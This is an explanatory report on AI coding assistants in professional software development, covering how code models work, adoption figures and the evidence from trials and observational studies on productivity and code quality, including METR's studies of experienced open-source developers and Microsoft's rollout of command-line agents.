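# AI coding assistants in professional software development: productivity, reliance and private code

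## What are AI coding assistants and how do professionals use them?

AI coding assistants are tools that use a language model to write, edit, explain or review software. The first widely used ones, such as GitHub Copilot, offered to finish the line a programmer was typing. More recent ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, take a request in ordinary English, change the files, run the tests and submit the result for a person to approve. In roughly five years, the assistants went from a convenience inside the code editor to writing most new code at Google and Anthropic, which both sell them. Researchers ran experiments throughout that period, and those from 2023 tested products very different from the ones on sale in December 2026.

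### How a language model writes code

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words and, in code, also brackets, operators and runs of spaces. For example, if a programmer has begun a function with two inputs, `a` and `b`, and the text so far ends in `return a +`, the model gives the token `b` a high probability and nearly every other token a low one. The surrounding software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a fifty-line function takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

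In symbols, the model assigns a sequence of tokens the probability

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. Training consists of making this product as large as possible on real text. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, use the same objective in their account of a model that Google trained on its own code.

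The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Training has two main stages, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers at length. In pre-training, a company runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, much of it from public sites such as GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model fresh from pre-training does little except continue text. It may follow a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

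Post-training makes the model useful as an assistant. The company first trains it further on examples of requests and good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Code suits this method well because a computer can run the code and check whether it works.

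A model's weights stay fixed after training. Anything else that should affect the answer, such as the file on the screen or an error message, has to go into the context window, which is the text the model can read at once. The model can't use a firm's private code unless someone trains it on that code or puts the code in the context window.

### Completion, chat and agents

Before language models, code editors relied on rule-based engines for code completion, which analysed the structure of the whole repository to suggest what could come next. According to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022), large models such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's PaLM had by then made longer and more complex suggestions possible, and products like Copilot had followed.

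Programmers seldom type at the end of a file, though, and plain next-token prediction uses only the text before the cursor. A technique called fill-in-the-middle addresses this by rearranging the training data. A program cuts a file into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then moves the middle to the end, with markers to show where each part begins. The middle is then an ordinary continuation of text that already includes the code on both sides. When a developer pauses in the middle of a file, the editor sends the model the code before and after the cursor in the same arrangement. Kini and colleagues also use a variant that puts the suffix first, so that the prefix leads directly into the middle, as it would in a normal file.

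Code completion has to be fast, which limits how much text the model can process and generate. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu et al., 2026) reports that Google caps the input at about 8,000 tokens and the output at 128. Software fills the input with the developer's recent edits in open files, then with passages whose words match those around the cursor. The editor also reuses earlier suggestions. If the model has proposed `Build()` after the letter B and the developer then types a u, the editor trims the old suggestion instead of running the model again. Over four weeks in March 2025, Google's developers accepted 45% of the suggestions that they either took or rejected, and the accepted suggestions averaged 62 characters. A rejection counted only if the suggestion had been visible for at least three-quarters of a second.

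Chat came next. A developer asks a question or describes a piece of code, and the model replies in prose and code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that between 2023 and 2025 people at the company used chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their editors. Inline editing removes the need to copy. In Google's version, Transform Code, the developer selects some lines and types an instruction, such as "add tests" or "fix", and the editor shows the proposed changes against the original. The instructions average 37 characters, and Tabachnyk and colleagues report that users send about eleven a week and accept 68% of the results.

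The third form, the coding agent, joins a model to a program that can carry out commands. The model can output a command to search the code, edit a file or run the tests. The program carries it out, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. Anthropic released Claude Code, which works from the command line, as a research preview in February 2025. Google's Gemini CLI is a similar tool.

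### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a customer reports that the export button in an accounting program produces an empty file whenever the list contains a refund. A developer hands the report to an agent. The agent's program places it in the context window along with a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running commands. The model first outputs a search for the word "export". The program runs the search and appends the results, and the model then opens the most likely file. It contains a function that turns amounts into text and stops with an error on negative numbers. The model writes a short test that exports a list with one refund. The test fails just as the customer described, so any repair can be checked against it.

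The first repair changes a few lines. The program then runs all the project's tests. The refund test passes, but an older test for the monthly statement now fails, because the statement uses the same function and needs negative amounts in brackets. That error message goes into the context window too, and the model produces a second edit that doesn't change the statement. Every test now passes, so the agent writes a summary of the fault and the change and opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it enters the shared code. If the reviewer objects, the comments go back to the agent and the loop starts again.

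Coding agents still work by next-token prediction, but unlike in chat, the results of the commands they run are added to the text they predict from. If a chat model invents a function name, nothing corrects it until a person tries the code, whereas an agent that runs the code gets an error message within seconds. Tests help only where a person or agent has written one that covers the case.

SWE-bench, a standard test of this skill, has the same structure. It gives the model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model's change must pass the project's own tests. Anthropic notes that within two years, models went from scores in the low single digits to solving nearly the whole set.

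### The rest of the job

Before anyone writes code, a professional software team finds out what customers or colleagues need, writes it down as requirements and chooses a design. Once the code is written, colleagues review it, and automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one, check that nothing else has broken. The team then releases the new version, often to a few users first, and watches for faults. Afterwards it maintains the software by fixing bugs, replacing outdated parts and adapting it as the systems around it change. Kini and colleagues say that most engineering effort in large organisations goes into changing and understanding existing systems, and they criticise common tests of code models for asking mainly for short, self-contained programs.

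Google, for example, keeps its code in a monorepo, a single shared repository with billions of lines. A proposed change, called a changelist, goes through automatic checks before and during review, while human reviewers look at correctness, ease of maintenance and test coverage. Much of the code relies on storage systems, libraries and tools that exist only inside Google, so training a model only on public code doesn't cover them. Developers also spend part of their day looking for information, and Google's logs record this time separately, from when they leave the editor to search internal pages until they return to writing code.

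Assistants are now used in several of these stages. Google wanted its adapted model to complete code, move old code to new interfaces and answer questions about internal systems. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic describes increasing levels of responsibility, from a request such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it", to an open question such as why a network slows down under load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. It says Claude handles the first two increasingly well but remains far behind people at choosing goals.

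### How many developers use them, and how much code comes from AI

Tabachnyk and colleagues used Google's logs to follow about 54,000 of the company's developers. Some 36,000 of them, or two-thirds, began using Transform Code during 2024. That is fast adoption, but it covers only one feature at a company that builds such tools. It is harder to tell who uses code completion, because its suggestions appear without developers asking for them.

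Coding agents spread unevenly at first. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests (PRs) made by three agents in 2,361 popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two of these PRs over the three months, and in 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors were involved in an agent's PR. These figures overstate ordinary use at the time because the dataset includes only projects where agents had submitted PRs. Anthropic later reported, in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. It also reported that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

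The best-known figures give the share of a company's code that AI writes, and they depend heavily on what is counted. Google's researchers have used two definitions. *AI in software engineering at Google*, from Google Research, divides the characters that developers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted and hand-typed characters. A later definition adds pasted text to the denominator, except for very long pastes and whole files. For the same four weeks in March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues get 70.6% without pasted text and 28.7% with it. Of every 100 characters counted under the later definition, about 29 came from AI, 12 were typed and 59 were pasted. Either definition can be reasonable, depending on the question, but headlines seldom make clear which one they use.

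Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the company-wide share was 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The 2024 figure is close to the 28.7% that counts pasted text, so the two may share a method, but Google has not confirmed this. In Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the 75% as new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which does not specify whether the share is measured in characters, lines or whole changes. Kini and colleagues put it at over 75% "written or drafted by AI", a wording that includes drafts engineers later rework.

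Anthropic's numbers are higher. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the company does not define a contribution there, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, or give the share that goes into use without human corrections. According to the amended filing, quoted in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A quarter earlier, Anthropic had put the rise at eight times for the typical engineer. Output need not have jumped sixfold in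 three months, because a few people running many agents can pull an average far above what is typical.

All of these shares measure code by quantity, so a long, repetitive test file counts for more than a one-line fix that took two days to find. They also leave out the time people spend on requirements, review and deciding what to build.

### What agents could do by late 2026

One measure of the tools' progress is the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR runs the best-known measurement of this kind. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least sixteen hours,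 near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

The way people work with the tools also changed. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer at Anthropic gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crash to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks, which had no clear specification, Claude Code sessions succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that by September the company's models were leading 26% of its AI research and development work.

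Most controlled trials of coding assistants took place between 2022 and 2025. Those from the first two years tested completion or early chat. Developers in a trial from early 2025 may have had an agent, but the best models that spring could handle only about an hour and a half of work on their own.

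## Do coding assistants make a developer faster on a given task?

A developer who finishes a task early with an assistant may have had an easy task or may usually work fast. Randomised trials address this by assigning the tool to people or tasks at random. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without the tool will be similar in other ways, so a clear difference in time most likely comes from the tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, describes the results of such trials on coding assistants as mostly but not uniformly positive.

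Some trials measure the time per task and others count finished tasks, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A tool that halves the time per task cuts time by 50% but raises the number of tasks finished in a day by 100%. Speedup here means the reduction in time. Chance also affects every result, since one group may happen to get quicker people or easier tasks. Researchers therefore give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fits the data. If the interval includes zero, the result is consistent with the tool making no difference.

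### Copilot on one small program

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 95 freelance programmers hired through Upwork in May and June 2022. Each had to write a small web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a page and returns the page or an error. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as they typed. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search. A programmer was done when the code passed twelve automatic tests, which everyone could read in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

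Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial shows a large gain but estimates its size imprecisely. The averages include only the 35 people in each group who finished. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which make Copilot.

The choice of task is a bigger limitation of the result than the authors' employers. Writing a small web server comes with exact instructions and no existing code to understand, while most professional work means changing large systems that other people wrote.

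Peng and colleagues also asked the programmers who had used Copilot how much it had helped them, and those who had not how much it would have helped. Both groups estimated an average gain of 35%, although the second group had seen only a one-minute video of the tool.

### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that three companies ran on developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, and Accenture began in July 2023 with 320. An anonymous Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer began in autumn 2023 with 3,054. The tool was again Copilot, and the main measure was the number of PRs each developer completed per week.

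The companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers but didn't require anyone to use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. But developers without access then began asking for it, and Microsoft ended the trial in May. At the manufacturer, everyone had access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without it.

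A direct comparison of invited and uninvited developers would therefore understate Copilot's effect on the people who used it. Cui and colleagues correct for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that invited developers complete 4% more PRs than the rest, and that 45% of them use Copilot, compared with 5% of the rest. If the invitation affects output only by getting people to use Copilot, the whole 4% comes from the extra 40% who use it, and their output rises by an average of about 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10%. The real calculation also adjusts for each developer's usual output and for slow weeks such as holidays, and gives the most weight to weeks when use differed most between the groups.

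By this method, Copilot's users at Microsoft completed 27% more PRs, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Accenture's estimate was 18% with a standard error of 19, and the manufacturer's was 54% with a standard error of 43, so neither of these trials can exclude zero by itself. Cui and colleagues pool the three with the formula

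pooled effect = Σ(βₑ / σₑ²) ÷ Σ(1 / σₑ²),

where βₑ is the estimate for company e and σₑ is its standard error. Precise trials count for more. Microsoft's gets 64% of the weight, Accenture's 30% and the manufacturer's 6%. The pooled result, from 4,867 developers, is 26.08% more completed PRs with a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives an interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

Accenture ran another trial but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants, and the records of who used Copilot are missing. Under a cautious assumption about who used it, the estimate is 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including that trial would lower the pooled gain to 21%.

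PRs are an imperfect measure of output because a developer can split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues argue that habits within each organisation keep the typical PR size stable. Results on other measures were mixed. The number of commits, the smaller changes that developers save as they work, rose by 14%, but this could be due to chance. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code nearly twice as often, but a smaller share of the attempts succeeded. They may have been accepting suggestions and then compiling to test them.

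If developers spent the whole working week coding, 26% more PRs would mean about 21% less time on each, far less than the 55.8% reduction in the JavaScript exercise. Cui and colleagues were not surprised that the effect was smaller. Copilot helps less with some kinds of real work, and developers may spend the time they save on things other than coding.

*Dear Diary* (2024), a randomized trial from a large software company, used surveys and a three-week diary rather than timing the work. Developers who used the tools came to see them as more useful and enjoyable, but didn't trust the generated code any more than before. The paper also cites an experiment at the bank ANZ, where programmers with Copilot had an average productivity gain of 42% on set tasks.

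### An enterprise task at Google

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google gave 96 of the company's full-time engineers the same task, so that they could compare completion times under the conditions of a large company (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Each engineer started from an existing change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that records messages from an invented product in Google's internal storage. They had to find the right internal code, edit unfamiliar files, update the tests and get everything to build.

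Half the engineers had three AI features in their editor: one completed code, one adapted pasted code to its surroundings and one changed code in response to a typed instruction. The other half switched the features off. The researchers took the times from the editor and related tools instead of asking the engineers.

In a study by Paradis and colleagues, engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance alone was about 4%. After adjustment for seniority, daily coding hours and habits of AI use, the estimated speedup rose to 21%, but the interval around it widened to include zero, running from 40% less time to about 3% more. The results support a moderate gain but don't firmly establish one, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of bias in testing their own company's tools.

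### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, wanted to study real work using tasks whose size AI couldn't change. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 developers of well-known open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code and had strict rules for accepting changes.

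Each developer earned $150 an hour and began by listing real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take more than two hours into smaller tasks. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. After submitting a PR and making the changes a reviewer asked for, the developer reported the total time. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, developers using AI couldn't appear more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces, as they could in a trial that counts PRs.

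When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues define the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. They estimate S at +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. AI made these developers slower.

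The plain ratio of the average times gives a bigger slowdown of 34%. The 19% figure corrects for the tasks with AI allowed, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Developers made these forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced them.

The developers had expected the opposite. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts who read a detailed description of the study were further off. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures come to:

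| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

A developer who had just spent 119 minutes on such a task would have believed, on average, that it took 80. The developers' forecasts matched the actual times fairly well (the correlation was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew which tasks were long but misjudged how AI affected them. In the JavaScript trial, developers underestimated the gain, guessing 35% when the measured figure was 55.8%. Developers guessed a moderate gain in both trials, although the tool saved more than half their time in one and added about a fifth in the other. Surveys that ask developers how much faster they are with AI depend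 on this kind of guess.

### Why these developers slowed down

The slowdown is puzzling partly because nobody had to use AI. Developers who noticed that the tool was slowing them down could have stopped using it, so the worst result should have been no change. Becker and colleagues think the developers kept using it because they believed it was helping. Of the 21 factors they examined, they found five likely to have contributed to the slowdown, including this over-optimism.

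Two other possible reasons for the slowdown are the developers' familiarity with their code and the size and age of their projects. The developers knew their code very well, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they had done before. One remarked that no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. The developers did find AI useful for unfamiliar work. One who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code is saved to the repository, thought that AI had saved three hours. In the large, old projects, AI also tended to make stray edits that took time to find and remove.

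The fourth factor was unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one lost at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before starting again by hand. Three-quarters of the developers read every line of the accepted code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks where AI was allowed. The last factor was the developers' unwritten knowledge that the model lacked, such as why an odd-looking line must stay for the sake of older data.

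Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds, and used 84 hours of it after discarding unreliable recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and a somewhat larger share with nothing happening on the screen.

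Several simpler explanations for the slowdown fit the data badly. Some developers were new to Cursor, but those who worked in a similar editor in both conditions also slowed down. The models were among the best at the time, and few developers broke the rules by using AI on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. It remains possible that developers overused AI, and some thought the experiment had led them to do so. Developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, which could mean that they took on more than the task required, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

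Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, since sixteen people are too few to test 21 explanations separately. The main result held up under other ways of measuring time and estimating the effect, but it applies to experts working on large projects they knew thoroughly, with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues consider it compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change in these projects by itself, although its changes lacked documentation, tests or the required style.

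### The follow-up and the missing tasks

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR started in August 2025. By then, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had spread among open-source developers. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. They did more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, with AI again allowed on a randomly chosen subset.

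This time, AI seems to have made developers faster. With AI allowed, tasks took returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup by itself. Still, the average for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size within a year, although only ten of the original sixteen took part again.

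METR (2026) nevertheless calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because of selection effects, which bias results when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to decline.

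Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. Six are delicate changes to old code, which an agent shortens to 95 minutes each. The other four are routine, such as renaming a setting wherever it occurs, and the agent shortens them to 20 minutes each. All ten take 1,000 minutes by hand and 650 with the agent (6 × 95 + 4 × 20), which is 35% less time.

If the developer is unwilling to do the routine tasks by hand and submits only the other six, the measured speedup is 5%. This is correct for those six tasks but far below the agent's speedup for the developer's work as a whole. Randomisation can't repair the error, because it applies only to the submitted tasks. If the developer holds back only two of the four routine tasks, the remaining eight take 800 minutes by hand and 610 with the agent, and the measured speedup is 24%. The measured speedup is also too low when the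 developers who gain most from AI refuse to join the trial.

Selection of this kind makes AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It is less clear which way other problems biased the estimates. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't tell how long each task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

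In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data to estimate how much selection might matter. The speedup across the whole sample was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the developer who gained most had a speedup of 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the biggest gains, which gives an overall speedup of 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speedups and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but the calculation shows that, with the missing tasks included, the gain could plausibly be several times larger than the measured one.

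### Trials of 2026 agents

METR's newer design gives everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Because there was only one task, participants couldn't hold any back. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured the gain from one model over another on a single research task, not the gain from having AI at all. A difference of that size between two models from 2026 is also a reason not to apply percentages from the 2025 trials to current tools.

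Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, compared work with and without an agent in a very small study. Four engineers at AKE Technologies, which programs industrial robots, did typical tasks, such as finding errors in a program or reversing a robot's path, on two days eight weeks apart. On the first day, two used the agent in the morning and two in the afternoon, and on the second day they swapped. The agent didn't make them faster, except on a task that needed a lot of repetitive code.

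The setting was difficult for an agent because the robots use a specialised programming language and the engineers check the movements in a visual simulation that the agent couldn't see. Customers' data had to stay in the building, so the company ran Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a single graphics processor. The finding therefore doesn't transfer well to web developers using the best commercial models, but it does fit METR's observation that AI helps less when much of the necessary knowledge isn't in the code. The solutions improved between the two days, but the researchers had changed the agent's setup in the meantime, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

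A much larger trial tested Claude Code on people who write code for research and not as their main job. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company, which sells the tool, randomly gave 400 social scientists two months of free access, starting in March 2026. Six months later, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not produced more papers. Six months may be too short for the extra projects to turn into publications. The control group could use AI too, and 25% of its members used it to clean data, against 34% of those with free access, so the trial compares more AI use with less.

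### Do juniors or seniors gain more?

In the early Copilot trials, less experienced developers seemed to gain more. This was the pattern in the JavaScript experiment, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that Copilot increased the number of pull requests completed by 39% among more recent hires and 13% among longer-serving developers. The increase was 40% for junior grades and 7% for senior grades. But the estimates are so noisy that chance could account for either gap. Longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, and the calculation still counts them as users from the day they first tried it, which lowers their estimated gain.

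In Google's trial, by contrast, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, but the difference was so small for a sample of 96 that it is close to no evidence. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI couldn't yet make up for a lack of skill on a complex task. In both their trial and the JavaScript one, people who spend more hours a day coding appear to gain more, though only the JavaScript trial shows this clearly.

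Familiarity with the code may explain part of the disagreement. At Microsoft, a long-serving developer probably knows the code well and needs suggestions less. At Google, all the participants were working on code they hadn't seen before, so senior engineers didn't have this advantage over the AI. METR's first trial is consistent with this explanation, since its developers lost the most time on the tasks they knew best. No trial has tested it by randomly assigning people familiar or unfamiliar code.

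With agents, experience with the tool may matter more than either. Among the four robotics engineers, AI expertise contributed more to success with the agent than robotics expertise did. The engineers gave the agent everything, including trivial changes they could have made faster by hand. In METR's first trial, however, developers who had already used Cursor slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

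## Do companies ship more software?

Companies that buy coding assistants care more about how much working software reaches their customers than about the time each task takes. Few firms will keep a popular tool from half their staff long enough for a randomised trial, so most evidence on the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 comes from people who chose to use them.

### Comparing output without randomising

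To measure a tool's effect, researchers have to estimate what its users would have produced without it. The users' earlier output is a poor guide because output also changes with holidays, deadlines and reorganisations. Colleagues who never adopted the tool are a poor guide too, because busy and curious engineers tend to try new things first.

A synthetic control uses the output of people who never used the tool to estimate what the adopters would have produced without it. Researchers find the weighted mix of several non-user groups' output that best tracked the adopters' output over a long period before the rollout, then calculate the same mix from the non-users' output afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mix comes to 0.50 merged PRs per engineer per day after the rollout, while the adopters merge 0.62. The estimated effect is 0.62 ÷ 0.50 − 1, or 24%. A public holiday cancels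 out because it lowers both figures, but a product launch that keeps only the adopters busy would look like an effect of the tool.

Another method compares weeks when an engineer uses the tool with weeks when the same engineer doesn't. Skill, seniority and team stay much the same from week to week, so they can't explain a difference. But the type of work and the hours can change.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

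*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* applies both methods to Microsoft, which offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. The engineers had had Copilot in their editors for years, so the study measures the effect of adding the new agents to the older tools. It covers 5 January to 29 April 2026 and counts PRs merged within 28 days of their creation.

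The researchers built a synthetic control for engineers who used either agent in the first week and had merged at least two PRs in a four-week period before the rollout. They randomly split a sample of non-users into ten groups, then weighted the groups so that their combined PR merges tracked the adopters' over 461 days of earlier data. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more PRs than the weighted groups predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

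A placebo test, which repeated the calculation with a false start date of 6 October 2025, gave −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. The adopters were therefore not already pulling clearly ahead of their colleagues in the autumn, though the interval is too wide to rule out a bias of several points.

The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The intervals for the two periods overlap so much that chance could explain the drop, but four months of data can't rule out the start of a slow decline.

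For the comparison within each engineer's own record, the researchers used the model

log(expected PRs of engineer i in week w) = αᵢ + τ_w + β_d.

Here αᵢ stands for the engineer's usual output, τ_w for whatever affected everyone that week, and β_d for the effect of using an agent on d days of the week, compared with not using one. Because the scale is logarithmic, a β of 0.41 multiplies output by about 1.5. Engineers merged 15.0% more PRs in weeks when they used an agent on three days and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more. An engineer who merges four PRs in a week without an agent would merge 4.6 with three days of use and 6 with five or more.

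The researchers call this an association, because engineers may have had lighter tasks in the weeks when they used the agents most. Time off could also inflate the result, because engineers on leave don't use the agent and merge few PRs, which lowers the baseline. The formula doesn't correct for this.

The 24% figure is more reliable, but it also depends on people who chose to use the tools. Engineers who, before the rollout, had created at least two PRs a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. The odds roughly tripled when more than a quarter of an engineer's colleagues under the same manager's manager had used it recently. The synthetic control accounts for adopters who were always more productive, but not for a team that adopted the agents because it expected a busy spring.

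Engineers merged 24.9% more PRs in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers used the two for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI suits the way Microsoft works. They work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the study. The ranking deserves less trust than the overall gain, which is close to what Atlassian found for its own product. Its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports 19% more merged PRs, based on 3,400 code repositories.

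### Cursor in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found a gain in output that didn't last. They searched GitHub for projects with a settings file for Cursor, the editor most developers used in METR's first trial, and took the file's date as the date of adoption. Most of the 806 projects they found adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they selected 1,380 projects without such a file, matched on language, age and recent activity. They then compared the change in the adopters' output with the change in the matched projects' output, a method called difference-in-differences.

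In the first month after adopting Cursor, developers added three to five times as many lines of code and made 55% more commits. By the third month, neither figure differed clearly from what He and colleagues would have expected without Cursor. The effects on the code itself lasted. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30% on average, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Much of this increase comes from having more code, but after allowing for size, He and colleagues still found that projects with Cursor had code about 9% more complex than similar projects without it.

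The extra complexity can explain only part of the fading output. He and colleagues find that projects with more complex code add fewer lines in the following month. But they estimate that complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, and the actual increases were far smaller.

They consider it more likely that developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. Output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor settings, a sign that the project was still using the tool. This isn't conclusive, since people also change settings more when they are busy with a project. The same pattern appears, more weakly, in projects with at least ten commits a month, so the tendency of small open-source projects to go quiet doesn't fully explain it.

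Microsoft's researchers offer two reasons why their result differs from that of He and colleagues. The first is that a project's average can fall as adoption spreads from enthusiasts to less interested colleagues. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the gain also faded in projects where Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits. The second is that agents in 2026 are better than Cursor was in 2024 and 2025.

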